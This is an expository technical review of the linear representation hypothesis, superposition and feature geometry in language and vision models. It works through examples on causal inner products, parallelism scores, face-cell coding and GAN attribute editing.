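Adding the probe direction (2, 1) to a context vector raises the log odds of a female word by 5, but also raises the log odds of a French word by 3. Adding (1, 2) raises the log odds of a female word by 4 and doesn't affect the language. The best vector for reading sex, (2, 1), therefore differs from the best vector for changing it, (1, 2), and the cosine between them is 0.8.

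### An inner product from word statistics

An inner product, such as the dot product, is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Training doesn't favour any particular inner product, because training depends on the vectors only through the products λ·γ. If we halved the first coordinate of every word vector in the example and doubled the first coordinate of every context vector, every probability would stay the same. But the directions for sex and language would become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine would fall from 0.6 to 0. The steering vector would become (2, 2), parallel to the probe.

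Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product, chosen to make causally separable concepts orthogonal. They proved that it converts each concept's probe direction into its steering direction, which unites the three versions of the hypothesis.

Finding this inner product directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. They instead assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French tells you little about whether it is female. One inner product that fits this assumption is

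⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using it is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions. The four words above have a variance of 2 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second, with no covariance. The inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is therefore 4/2 − 1/0.5 = 0. Other inner products fit the assumption too, and Park and colleagues had no principle for preferring this one.

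"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The study estimated each concept's direction from all but one of its word pairs, then checked whether the difference between the remaining two words' vectors pointed the same way. It generally did so far more than the difference between random words. Pairs linking a thing to its parts, such as "bus" and "seats", were a clear exception. In a steering test, adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

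Most causally separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. In LLaMA-2, most were also roughly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, but in Gemma-2B they were not.

### Whitening and meaningless concepts

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost any concepts nearly orthogonal, even meaningless ones. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal to each other. "Toaster" minus "penguin" is then exactly orthogonal to "kiwi" minus "tornado". Real vocabularies are too large for this (LLaMA-2 has 32,000 entries but only 4,096 dimensions), but arbitrary directions in thousands of dimensions are already nearly orthogonal.

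*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* supports this. It repeats a later analysis by Park and other colleagues, using five categories of unrelated words, and finds that these look as orthogonal as real categories of animals. Categories built from the random word vectors of an untrained model also looked as orthogonal, as did joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

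Near-zero values are therefore not evidence that a model keeps concepts apart. This also weakens the steering test. At the last layer, a steering vector's effect on another concept equals the inner product of the two concepts' directions times the steering strength, so testing whether steering sex affects language is the same as measuring whether the sex and language directions are orthogonal. A steering vector for unrelated concepts, such as toasters and penguins, would also pass.

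Some of the overlap that Park and colleagues found between related concepts might be equally uninformative. English-to-French overlapped with French-to-German, which also involves French, but not with German-to-Spanish. Even if all word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, two difference vectors that share a word would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5.

The objection does not apply to the test with left-out pairs. A direction estimated from some nonsense pairs should not be expected to match another nonsense pair, but the directions for real concepts did match the pairs left out of the estimate. The evidence for linearity is therefore much stronger than the evidence for orthogonality. Lee and colleagues point out that both apply only to the last layer, because the theory depends on the formula that turns context vectors into word probabilities.

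In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the problem. Any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps parallel vectors parallel and maps planes to planes, but it can change angles and lengths. So the linear representation hypothesis itself doesn't need an inner product, although much of the evidence researchers offer for it does.

Whether the cosine between two feature directions is meaningful depends on where in the network it is measured. In transformers, which most language models use, attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors through dot products. Any invertible linear change to the queries, with a compensating change to the keys, leaves the outputs unchanged. The cosine between two query directions therefore reflects how training happened to arrange the weights rather than what the model computes. This freedom doesn't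 affect the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so it doesn't rule out using cosines there.

### Learning from incomplete combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a different reason to expect orthogonality. No training set contains every combination of attributes, so a vision system may have to recognise an old man after learning only from young men and women of all ages. They asked how a network must arrange its activation vectors if a linear readout is to manage this, and set three conditions:

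- Divisibility: the readout has a region of the space for every combination of attributes.
- Transferability: a readout trained on some of the combinations classifies all of them correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different selections of combinations give the same probabilities.

They proved that, when each attribute has two values, these conditions force every activation vector to be a sum of one part per attribute, with orthogonal directions for different attributes. The proof assumes that gradient descent trains the readout with a standard classification loss. It covers selections with one more than half of all the combinations, and minimal selections with a starting combination plus, for each attribute, one combination that changes only that attribute.

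With two attributes, both rules select three of the four combinations. The table gives two possible layouts for age and sex.

| Face | Orthogonal layout | Oblique layout |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Old woman | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Young man | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Old man | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

With enough training, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which runs through the middle of the narrowest gap between the young and old faces. In the orthogonal layout, the age boundary is where the first coordinate equals 0.5, whichever face is missing from training, and the missing face is always on the correct side.

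In the oblique layout, training without the old man puts the boundary where the first coordinate minus the second equals 0.5. That difference is 1 for the old man, so the readout correctly classifies him as old. But when the old woman is left out instead, the closest young and old faces are the young man and the old man, and the boundary falls where the first coordinate is 1.5. The old woman's first coordinate is 1, so the readout wrongly classifies her as young.

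The oblique layout is just as additive as the orthogonal one, and a readout trained on all four faces would get them all right. The overlap is a problem when the readout has to learn from only some of the faces.

The general proof works similarly. Stability and the widest margin together force every training example to be exactly on the edge of the margin, so changing sex can't change the score for age. The weights for age must therefore point along the age direction and be orthogonal to the sex direction.

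This argument still depends on the choice of inner product. A linear change of coordinates turns the oblique layout into the orthogonal one, and the readout then generalises correctly. The theorem defines angles in the coordinates in which gradient descent searches for the widest margin, while Park and colleagues define them using the statistics of the vocabulary, so two attributes can be orthogonal under one definition but not the other.

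The conditions are also stricter than anything in normal practice. They require identical probabilities from every permitted selection and assume a fixed network with a retrained readout, whereas real models learn their features from one dataset.

Uselis and colleagues therefore measured how close existing models come to having linear and orthogonal features. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. On three sets of images with systematically varied attributes, they estimated each attribute value's contribution to a model's representations by averaging the representations of all images that shared that value. Sums of these contributions explained 40–60% of the variance after whitening, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Changes within one attribute had cosines of about 0.53–0.55 with each other, compared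 with about 0.09–0.12 between changes in different attributes.

The attribute directions in an untrained network had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.32, higher than in the trained models, so training seems to separate them. But the trained models' attribute directions are still less orthogonal than random directions in 512 dimensions, which average 0.035.

When the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations, models with a more additive structure also did better on the unseen combinations. This fits the theory, but it's a correlation across models, and better models might improve on both measures for some other reason.

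### The parallelism score

In a separate line of work, neuroscientists call a representation abstract if an attribute's direction stays the same across contexts. Work presented at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) found abstract representations in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys doing a learning task, and in a simulated network trained by backpropagation.

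The usual measure is the parallelism score, the cosine between an attribute's directions in two contexts. It needs only four points:

| | Young | Old | Change from young to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (0, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Man | (7, 1) | (10, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Change from woman to man | (7, 1) | (5, 5) | |

The score for age is 15/25 = 0.6, and the score for sex is 40/50 = 0.8.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain what lowers the score. The average change with age is (4, 2). The women's change differs from it by (1, −2) and the men's by (−1, 2). This difference is the interaction, or the part of ageing that depends on sex. If the interaction is orthogonal to the average change, as it is here, then

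score = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the average change. For age, ν is 5/20, which gives 0.6. The interaction is the same for sex, but the average change is larger, (6, 3), so ν is only 5/45 and the score is 0.8.

Yang and colleagues also show that a score of 1 is equivalent to the subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which changing a feature always moves the vector in the same direction, but not necessarily by the same distance. The score could therefore be 1 even if ageing moved men's vectors twice as far as women's. The additive structure in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues is stricter, because it also requires the distance to be the same. The score compares averages, so it can be 1 even if individual faces scatter widely around them.

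An invertible linear change of coordinates can change an intermediate score such as 0.6, but it always leaves a score of exactly 1 the same. Two laboratories that scale their units differently could therefore agree that one direction is constant but disagree about how close another is to constant.

The score predicts how well a probe transfers from one context to another. Suppose we train an age probe on the women in the table, move its threshold to the midpoint between young and old men, and test it on men. If the men's projections have a standard deviation of 1 within each age group, the expected error is about 7%. With a score of 1 the error would be 0.6%, and with a score of 0 the probe would do no better than chance.

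Training doesn't always push the score to 1. For a simple two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues calculated the score at the end of training:

final score = (1 − √(νₓν_y))/(1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ and ν_y are the ratio ν for the inputs and for the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final score is 1. Labels that list age and sex separately have no interaction, so they should produce perfectly parallel directions. Predicting the next word does not guarantee this. In the theory, networks whose units set negative values to zero depend more on the inputs, and can end with a score below 1 even when the targets have no interaction.

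They also proved that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity never strengthen an attribute's parallelism and usually weaken it. To test this in Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the nonlinearity from one block just before measuring. The parallelism score rose for all 18 language pairs they tested, but transferred probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

Brains show some of the same trends. In recordings from macaques, Yang and colleagues found higher scores in the inferotemporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area, for whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons during training. The neurons' shape preferences in two sets of stimuli were not significantly correlated at first (0.15), but the correlation rose to 0.48 after learning. Decoding accuracy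 for shape within one set did not change. So a brain can hold decodable information about an attribute well before it represents that attribute the same way in different contexts.

### Circles, spirals and threes

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) presents evidence that language models use multidimensional features as well as one-dimensional ones, and the best-known example is the circle of weekdays. Seven days after Monday is Monday again, but if each day added a positive multiple of the same vector, seven steps would end far from the starting point. When the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90.

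Yao and colleagues argue, however, that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. The circle lies in a plane, and any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps it in a plane. A researcher could still read the day from two weighted sums and change it by rotating the vector within the plane.

Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, including spirals for numbers in language models doing addition and concentric arrangements for word position in a recurrent network. Linearity can also depend on how often a relation appears in a model's training data. In two language models, researchers found linear representations for frequent relations, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

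An apparent exception to linearity may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature. Linear probes on a network trained on the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether 46 vision models represent the same change with a shared direction in images that have little in common. They tested ten kinds of change. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They matched each image of two with a similar image of three, estimated a direction from the differences, and measured its cosine similarity to the differences in another type of image. A result passed if the cosines were significantly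 higher than for random pairs of images.

| Change | Passed within one image type | Passed between image types |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young to old (faces and hands) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. In one model trained on labelled images, the directions for the change from two to three had average cosines of 0.45 to 0.59 within an image type and at most 0.05 between types. CLIP passed every comparison between types for this change, perhaps because the word "three" appears in captions for both fingers and dots.

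The near-perfect results within image types are less impressive than they look, because any two groups of images with different average vectors will tend to produce a consistent difference. Passing between types doesn't guarantee a strong shared direction either, since some of CLIP's passing results had average cosines of only about 0.1. Still, for all ten changes, models with stronger directions within image types tended to have stronger shared ones.

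Age may transfer so well between faces and hands because the visual cues are similar. Wrinkles look much the same on both, whereas three fingers look nothing like a handwritten 3.

### Where face cells fit

The face experiments described earlier didn't measure parallelism scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about these theories. The population formula for macaque face cells, R = SF + C, implies that a given change in a face's coordinates moves the response by the same vector from any starting point. If the formula held exactly, and if ageing changed everyone's coordinates in the same way, the parallelism score for age would be 1 across sexes and identities. The good fit of the axis model therefore supports the prediction of additive structure, but not the prediction of orthogonality, because the formula allows any angle between the age and sex directions.

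Ageing probably doesn't change everyone's coordinates in the same way, though. Men and women differ in how their hairlines and skin change, for example, so the inputs already contain what Yang and colleagues call an interaction. This is another possible reason, besides separate neurons or separate averages, why aftereffects differ between male and female faces. To test whether training makes the age direction more consistent than it is in the faces themselves, one could compute the parallelism score for age in a PCA face space and in each layer of a face-recognition network.

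The cells whose axes change during a response resemble the vision models with fragmented linearity. Treating early and late responses as two contexts could give scores near or below zero, even though a linear code describes each period fairly well. The similarity is only in the geometry, and a change within a tenth of a second in one brain area probably has a different cause from a difference between image types in a trained network.

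Distinctiveness is a clearer exception to the strong form of the hypothesis. It increases from the average face towards both a face and its anti-face, so it can't rise steadily along any direction in face space. But a weighted sum of firing rates in a population of neurons with V-shaped tuning can measure distinctiveness, so it can still correspond to a direction in the space of neural responses.

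## Superposition and the number of features

A layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to each other. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Garg and colleagues think language models probably need it, because producing text involves a vast number of concepts. The face code does not seem to use it.

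### Toy models with sparse features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features and then rebuild it. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network turned the list x into a vector h with fewer dimensions:

h = Wx

rebuilt x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalised errors on important features more heavily.

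When every feature was active on every input, a network with five features and two dimensions gave orthogonal directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network could keep more of them. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU always kept only as many features as they had dimensions, much as PCA would.

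The reason is easiest to see in a case that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through, in which two on/off features share a single dimension, h. One feature adds 1 to h and the other subtracts 1. ReLU(h) reads the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads the second. Both readings are right unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both readings are 0. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are on for only 0.25% of inputs, and the readings explain about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are.

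### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions can fit in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the cosine between any two is −0.5. The decoder reads a feature by projecting h onto that feature's direction and applying the ReLU.

| Values of the three features | Projections | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
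| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Interference is the unwanted contribution of one feature to another's reading. When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading, and a weak feature's reading can fall to zero. When all three are equally active, the vector is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

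Sparsity determines how much this matters. If three features are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on 0.7% of inputs, compared with 97% if each is active on 90%.

Some arrangements also produce positive interference. In a pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature raises its neighbours' readings. A slightly negative b removes small false readings but also shrinks the true ones. The toy networks compensated with longer feature vectors.

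Elhage and colleagues found triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, but suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since proved that such shapes arise in the toy model when the features use all its capacity. They also point out that features can overlap for reasons other than saving space. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can share dimensions to save space because they rarely appear in the same text, but rock, paper and scissors might form a triangle because of how they relate to each other. The circle of weekdays is a similar case.

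### Fifty dimensions and two hundred cells

Chang and Tsao decoded 50 face coordinates from 205 cells, or about four cells per coordinate. The cells therefore have enough dimensions to represent these coordinates without superposition, even though their preferred axes overlap.

Face coordinates aren't sparse. Every face has a width, an age and a skin tone, so almost every face has a nonzero value on almost every coordinate. If a brain represented 100 such coordinates in 50 dimensions, they would interfere on every face.

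The number of people in the world doesn't change this count. Even if viewers could distinguish only two values on each dimension, 50 dimensions would give 2⁵⁰ different faces, or about a million billion. Each identity is a point in the space and doesn't need its own direction.

The comparison applies only to the features that the researchers measured. They chose the 50 dimensions and recorded only a sample of the cells. The cells may also represent properties that the face model leaves out. Counting the dimensions of the responses wouldn't reveal these features, because 205 cells can't vary along more than 205 dimensions, however many features they represent. Late face responses spread over more dimensions than early ones, but this is therefore not a sign of superposition.

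### One feature per familiar person

The count changes if each familiar person is a separate feature, equal to 1 when that person is in view and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows 5,000 people then has 5,000 very sparse features, which could in principle still fit into 50 dimensions. Suppose each person is represented by a random unit vector, and the viewer recognises a person when the projection of the current activity onto that person's vector exceeds 0.8. Among the 12.5 million pairs of people, even the two closest vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.66. With one person in view and no noise, the viewer would therefore recognise only that person.

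If ten people are in view and their vectors are added together, the projections for absent people have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The viewer would then wrongly recognise about 180 absent people and miss about three of the ten in view. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it only has to represent one item at a time.

The same 50-dimensional code therefore has no superposition if we count each coordinate as a feature, but has 100 features per dimension if we count each person as one. Anyone who claims that a brain or network uses superposition has to specify which features they are counting.

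Real faces would be harder to separate than random directions, because relatives look alike. A feature for a person could also include a name, a job and shared memories, so its direction need not lie in face space. The human amygdala and hippocampus are a better place to look for such features than face patches. Among the neurons recorded there that responded to several celebrities, most responded to people who didn't all look alike. These neurons might belong to overlapping codes for individuals, or they might respond to something else the people have in common.

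### Four properties that look alike

Some of the confusion comes from an older meaning of "superposition", which *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes as additivity, meaning that the vector for two things together is the sum of their separate vectors. In an image network, for example, adding the vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gave roughly the vector for a picture of both. The axis model of face cells is additive in its coordinates, but an additive code can have far fewer features than dimensions.

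Three other properties are also easy to mistake for superposition in the sense used here:

| Property | Meaning | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Oblique axes | Different cells' preferred axes are not at right angles | The angles between preferred axes |
| Mixed selectivity | A cell responds to a combination of variables | Whether the variables affect the cell jointly, and whether their effects simply add up |
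| Polysemantic units | One unit responds to several unrelated properties | That unit's responses to a wide range of inputs |
| Superposition | Features with overlapping directions outnumber dimensions | How many features one decoder can recover, compared with the number of dimensions |

Oblique axes are unavoidable whenever cells outnumber the dimensions of the stimulus. Superposition requires the reverse, with features outnumbering the dimensions of the response.

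Nonlinear mixed selectivity can increase the number of dimensions a population uses. If one cell responds to age, another to sex, and a third to their product, two variables produce responses in three dimensions. A linear readout can then pick out "old men and young women" as a group, which it couldn't do from the first two cells alone. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues found this kind of expansion in recordings of prefrontal neurons, according to Shi and colleagues.

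A rotation can make units polysemantic by mixing their responses, but it leaves the features' directions orthogonal. The mixed units that Parde and colleagues found in a face-recognition network are therefore not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose during training even though the layer had room to give every feature its own direction.

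To test for superposition itself, Shi and colleagues propose a "packing degree". It is the number of features with overlapping directions that a single decoder can recover to a set accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. Orthogonal directions can't give a value above 1. The triangle gives 1.5 if its features are sparse enough and the decoder uses a ReLU. For 50 coordinates in 205 cells, the value can't exceed 0.24. The result depends on the decoder, the accuracy required and how often the features are active, so a packing degree means little unless the researcher reports all three.

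This test is hard to run on a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that the summed activations of three neurons almost perfectly distinguished one compound word from other word pairs that shared part of it. Each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. The researchers interpreted this as superposition but, as Shi and colleagues note, didn't show that the model had more features than neurons.

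Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features without listing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. One dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, about 12 million of which are ever active. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and several entries may describe the same feature, so neither number is a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

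### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. They distinguished storing features linearly, as a sum of feature vectors each multiplied by its feature's value, from reading them linearly, with probes that recover each value to within an error ε.

Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

- With nonlinear reading, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, by earlier results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
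- With linear reading, k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed to read them nonlinearly but nearly quadruples the width needed to read them linearly. The total number of features, m, matters much less because the required width depends on log m, which only doubles when m is squared.

The proof of the upper bound for linear reading uses random directions. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, k active features together change a reading by less than ε.

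To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider a table in which the entry in row i, column j is the reading of feature i when only feature j is active at full strength. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others should be close to 0. But every entry is a dot product of two vectors with d coordinates, so the table has rank at most d, and Alon proved in 2003 that a low-rank table of this kind must have some large entries off the diagonal. Applying this result to every sufficiently large group of features shows that at least one feature receives interference larger than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, so an input with those k features active produces an error above ε.

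These bounds cover the worst possible input, and typical inputs need far fewer dimensions. For a million features with ten active, the random construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to guarantee errors below 0.5. But with random directions in 4,096 dimensions and ten features active at full strength, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the largest false reading among a million features would be about 0.24. With 1,000 active features, the standard deviation rises to about 0.5, and readings become unreliable.

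Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to each linear readout doesn't greatly increase capacity in the worst case. This is compatible with the large benefit of the ReLU in the toy models, because those models minimise average error on sparse inputs.

### Writing and reading directions

In a linear code, each feature has a writing vector, which is its attribute direction, and a reading vector, which is the linear probe that recovers its value. A feature's reading vector must have a dot product of about 1 with its own writing vector and about 0 with every other feature's writing vector. Here is an example in four dimensions:

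| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
| Age | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Sex | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

A face with the value 2 for age and −1 for sex produces the activation vector (2, −1, 3, 0). Its dot products with the reading vectors for age and sex are exactly 2 and −1, even though the writing and reading vectors for age have a cosine of 0.1 and the writing vectors for age and sex have a cosine of 0.9.

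The proof by Garg and colleagues generalises this construction. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors, one per feature, then add a large shared component to all the writing vectors and a different one to all the reading vectors. The two shared components are nearly orthogonal, so they hardly affect the readings. Making them larger brings the angle between a feature's writing and reading vectors as close to 90 degrees as desired, and makes all the writing vectors point in nearly the same direction. This increases the number of dimensions by at most a constant factor.

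Limiting the vectors' lengths rules this out. If no writing or reading vector is longer than L, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/L². In the example, L² is 10 and the error ε is zero, so its cosine of 0.1 is the smallest possible. If all the vectors have length 1, then as ε approaches zero, each feature's writing and reading vectors converge and different features become orthogonal.

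The proof shows that such arrangements are possible, but doesn't show that training produces them. To find out whether a network confuses two features, researchers should compare one feature's reading vector with the other's writing vector, not the two writing vectors with each other.

### Dense faces and sparse language

Superposition would be useful to a language model for features that are much rarer than the attributes of a face. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with only a modest public presence. Language models contain information about such people, although they presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). Age and face width, by contrast, have a value for every face and vary continuously. Toy models predict superposition for rare features and something closer to PCA for dense ones, so the fact that the face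 code doesn't need superposition is weak evidence about language models.

Standard similarity scores between face cells and a network wouldn't settle the question either. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that these scores depend on how systems pack their features as well as on which features they have. If two systems store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions each, using independent random directions, their expected similarity is only about 0.09. A decoder could still recover every feature from both if the features were sparse enough. A brain area and a network layer can therefore have identical features and still get a low score.

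An experiment that uses only faces may miss superposition, even in a network that uses it heavily. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on groups of features that tended to occur together, and found that the directions within each group were nearly orthogonal, although the network as a whole used superposition. Facial attributes always occur together, so their directions could be nearly orthogonal whether or not the network represents other features in superposition.

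## Moving a representation along a direction

If two attribute directions overlap, adding one to an activation vector should change both attributes. Face editing makes this easy to check, because anyone can see when an edit meant to age a face also adds glasses.

### Editing a face by adding a vector

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for attribute directions among the latent codes of a face-generating GAN called PGGAN. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *InterFaceGAN*, which is also the name of the method:

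1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes z, each with 512 numbers.
2. Score every face for age, sex, smiling, glasses and head pose, using a separate network trained on labelled photographs.
3. For each attribute, take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fit a linear classifier to the codes of most of them.
4. Take the direction n at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1.

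Replacing z with z + αn then edits the face, and α sets the strength of the edit. The five boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of the clear cases left out of the fitting. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose, although the scoring network's mistakes on ambiguous faces may explain part of the drop.

The method assumes that an attribute's score is λ(n·z), where λ is how fast the score changes along n. For several attributes, the list of scores is s = ΛNᵀz, where each column of N is one attribute's direction and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the λ values. PGGAN draws z from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, so the covariance matrix of the scores is ΛNᵀNΛ. For two attributes, the off-diagonal entry is λ₁λ₂(n₁ᵀn₂). Dividing it by the two standard deviations, λ₁ and λ₂, leaves n₁ᵀn₂, the cosine between the directions. The cosine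 should therefore equal the correlation between the two attributes across generated faces, and it nearly does:

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation across generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Sex and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and smiling | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The 2020 study found very similar correlations in the photographs that PGGAN had learned from, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. If the scores are linear in z, the directions must overlap for PGGAN to reproduce these correlations, because orthogonal directions for age and sex would make the two attributes uncorrelated in the generated faces. Orthogonality and zero correlation are equivalent here only because the codes vary equally in all directions. One weakness is that a single scoring network rated both the real and generated faces. If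 it tends to rate people with glasses as older, it would inflate the correlation between age and glasses in both sets.

### Removing side effects by projection

Suppose the age direction n₁ and the sex direction n₂ have a cosine of 0.4, and both λ values are 1. A step of 3 along n₁ raises the age score by 3 and moves the sex score by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 towards male. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract from n₁ its projection onto n₂, which gives n₁ − 0.4n₂.

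| Step of α = 3 along | Change in age score | Change in sex score |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 3 | 1.2 |
| n₁ − 0.4n₂ | 2.52 | 0 |

The side effect disappears, and 84% of the intended change per unit of α remains (1 − 0.4²). Restoring the full change takes an α of 3.57, which moves the code by 3.27 because the new direction's length is slightly less than 1. With a cosine of 0.9, only 19% remains, and the code has to move by 6.9 for the same change in age.

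In PGGAN, the projected age direction made people look older without also making them look male. But the cosine between two directions doesn't predict every side effect. When Shen and colleagues rescored the edited faces, moving along the age direction had barely changed the glasses score, while moving along the glasses direction had raised the age score a lot. The cosine between the two directions is the same whichever one is used for the edit, so it can't explain this asymmetry.

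A second network, StyleGAN, shows more clearly that orthogonality between fitted directions does not guarantee a clean edit. It converts z into an intermediate code whose distribution is unrestricted, and almost all the attribute directions in that space were orthogonal. Yet moving a code along the age direction still added glasses. Projection couldn't help, because the age direction had almost no glasses component to subtract. Shen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned ageing and glasses as one combined style. Another possible explanation is that the directions came from classifier boundaries, and a direction that reads an attribute can differ from the one needed to edit it.

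### Single facial movements in a diffusion model

The same problems occur in newer image generators. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) notes that the attribute directions used for editing in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are often not orthogonal. Instead of using directions, it trains a network to make the edits.

In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) kept linear directions but tried to stop them from changing other attributes. They edited 12 action units, the small facial movements that make up expressions, in a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses a face into a code and rebuilds the face from it. Action units often occur together, so a direction fitted to one tends to pick up others. Where labels for the other units were available, the researchers included them when fitting the direction,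 to keep their effects out of it. For attributes without such labels, such as glasses, they projected out the attribute's direction instead. They warn that projection can weaken the intended edit when the attributes genuinely overlap, and they chose by trial which directions to project out.

They also found that, even with a clean direction, adding "one unit of smile" to a half-smiling face gives a different result from adding it to a neutral face. They therefore trained a second, nonlinear model to make each generated face neutral before editing it.

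The average absolute correlation between action units fell from 0.16 in real images to 0.09 in the generated ones. Perfect edits would also have produced about 0.09, because each generated image had exactly one of the 12 units switched on, and that design alone gives any two units a correlation of −1/11. The result is compatible with clean edits but doesn't prove them, because positive and negative errors can cancel out in an average of absolute values.

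### Reference points in language models

Steering a language model also moves a representation along a direction, but the output is text. The face literature gives reason to expect that edits will need a reference point, that changing one attribute will also change attributes correlated with it, and that large steps will leave the natural range. It also suggests that one direction may not suit every context.

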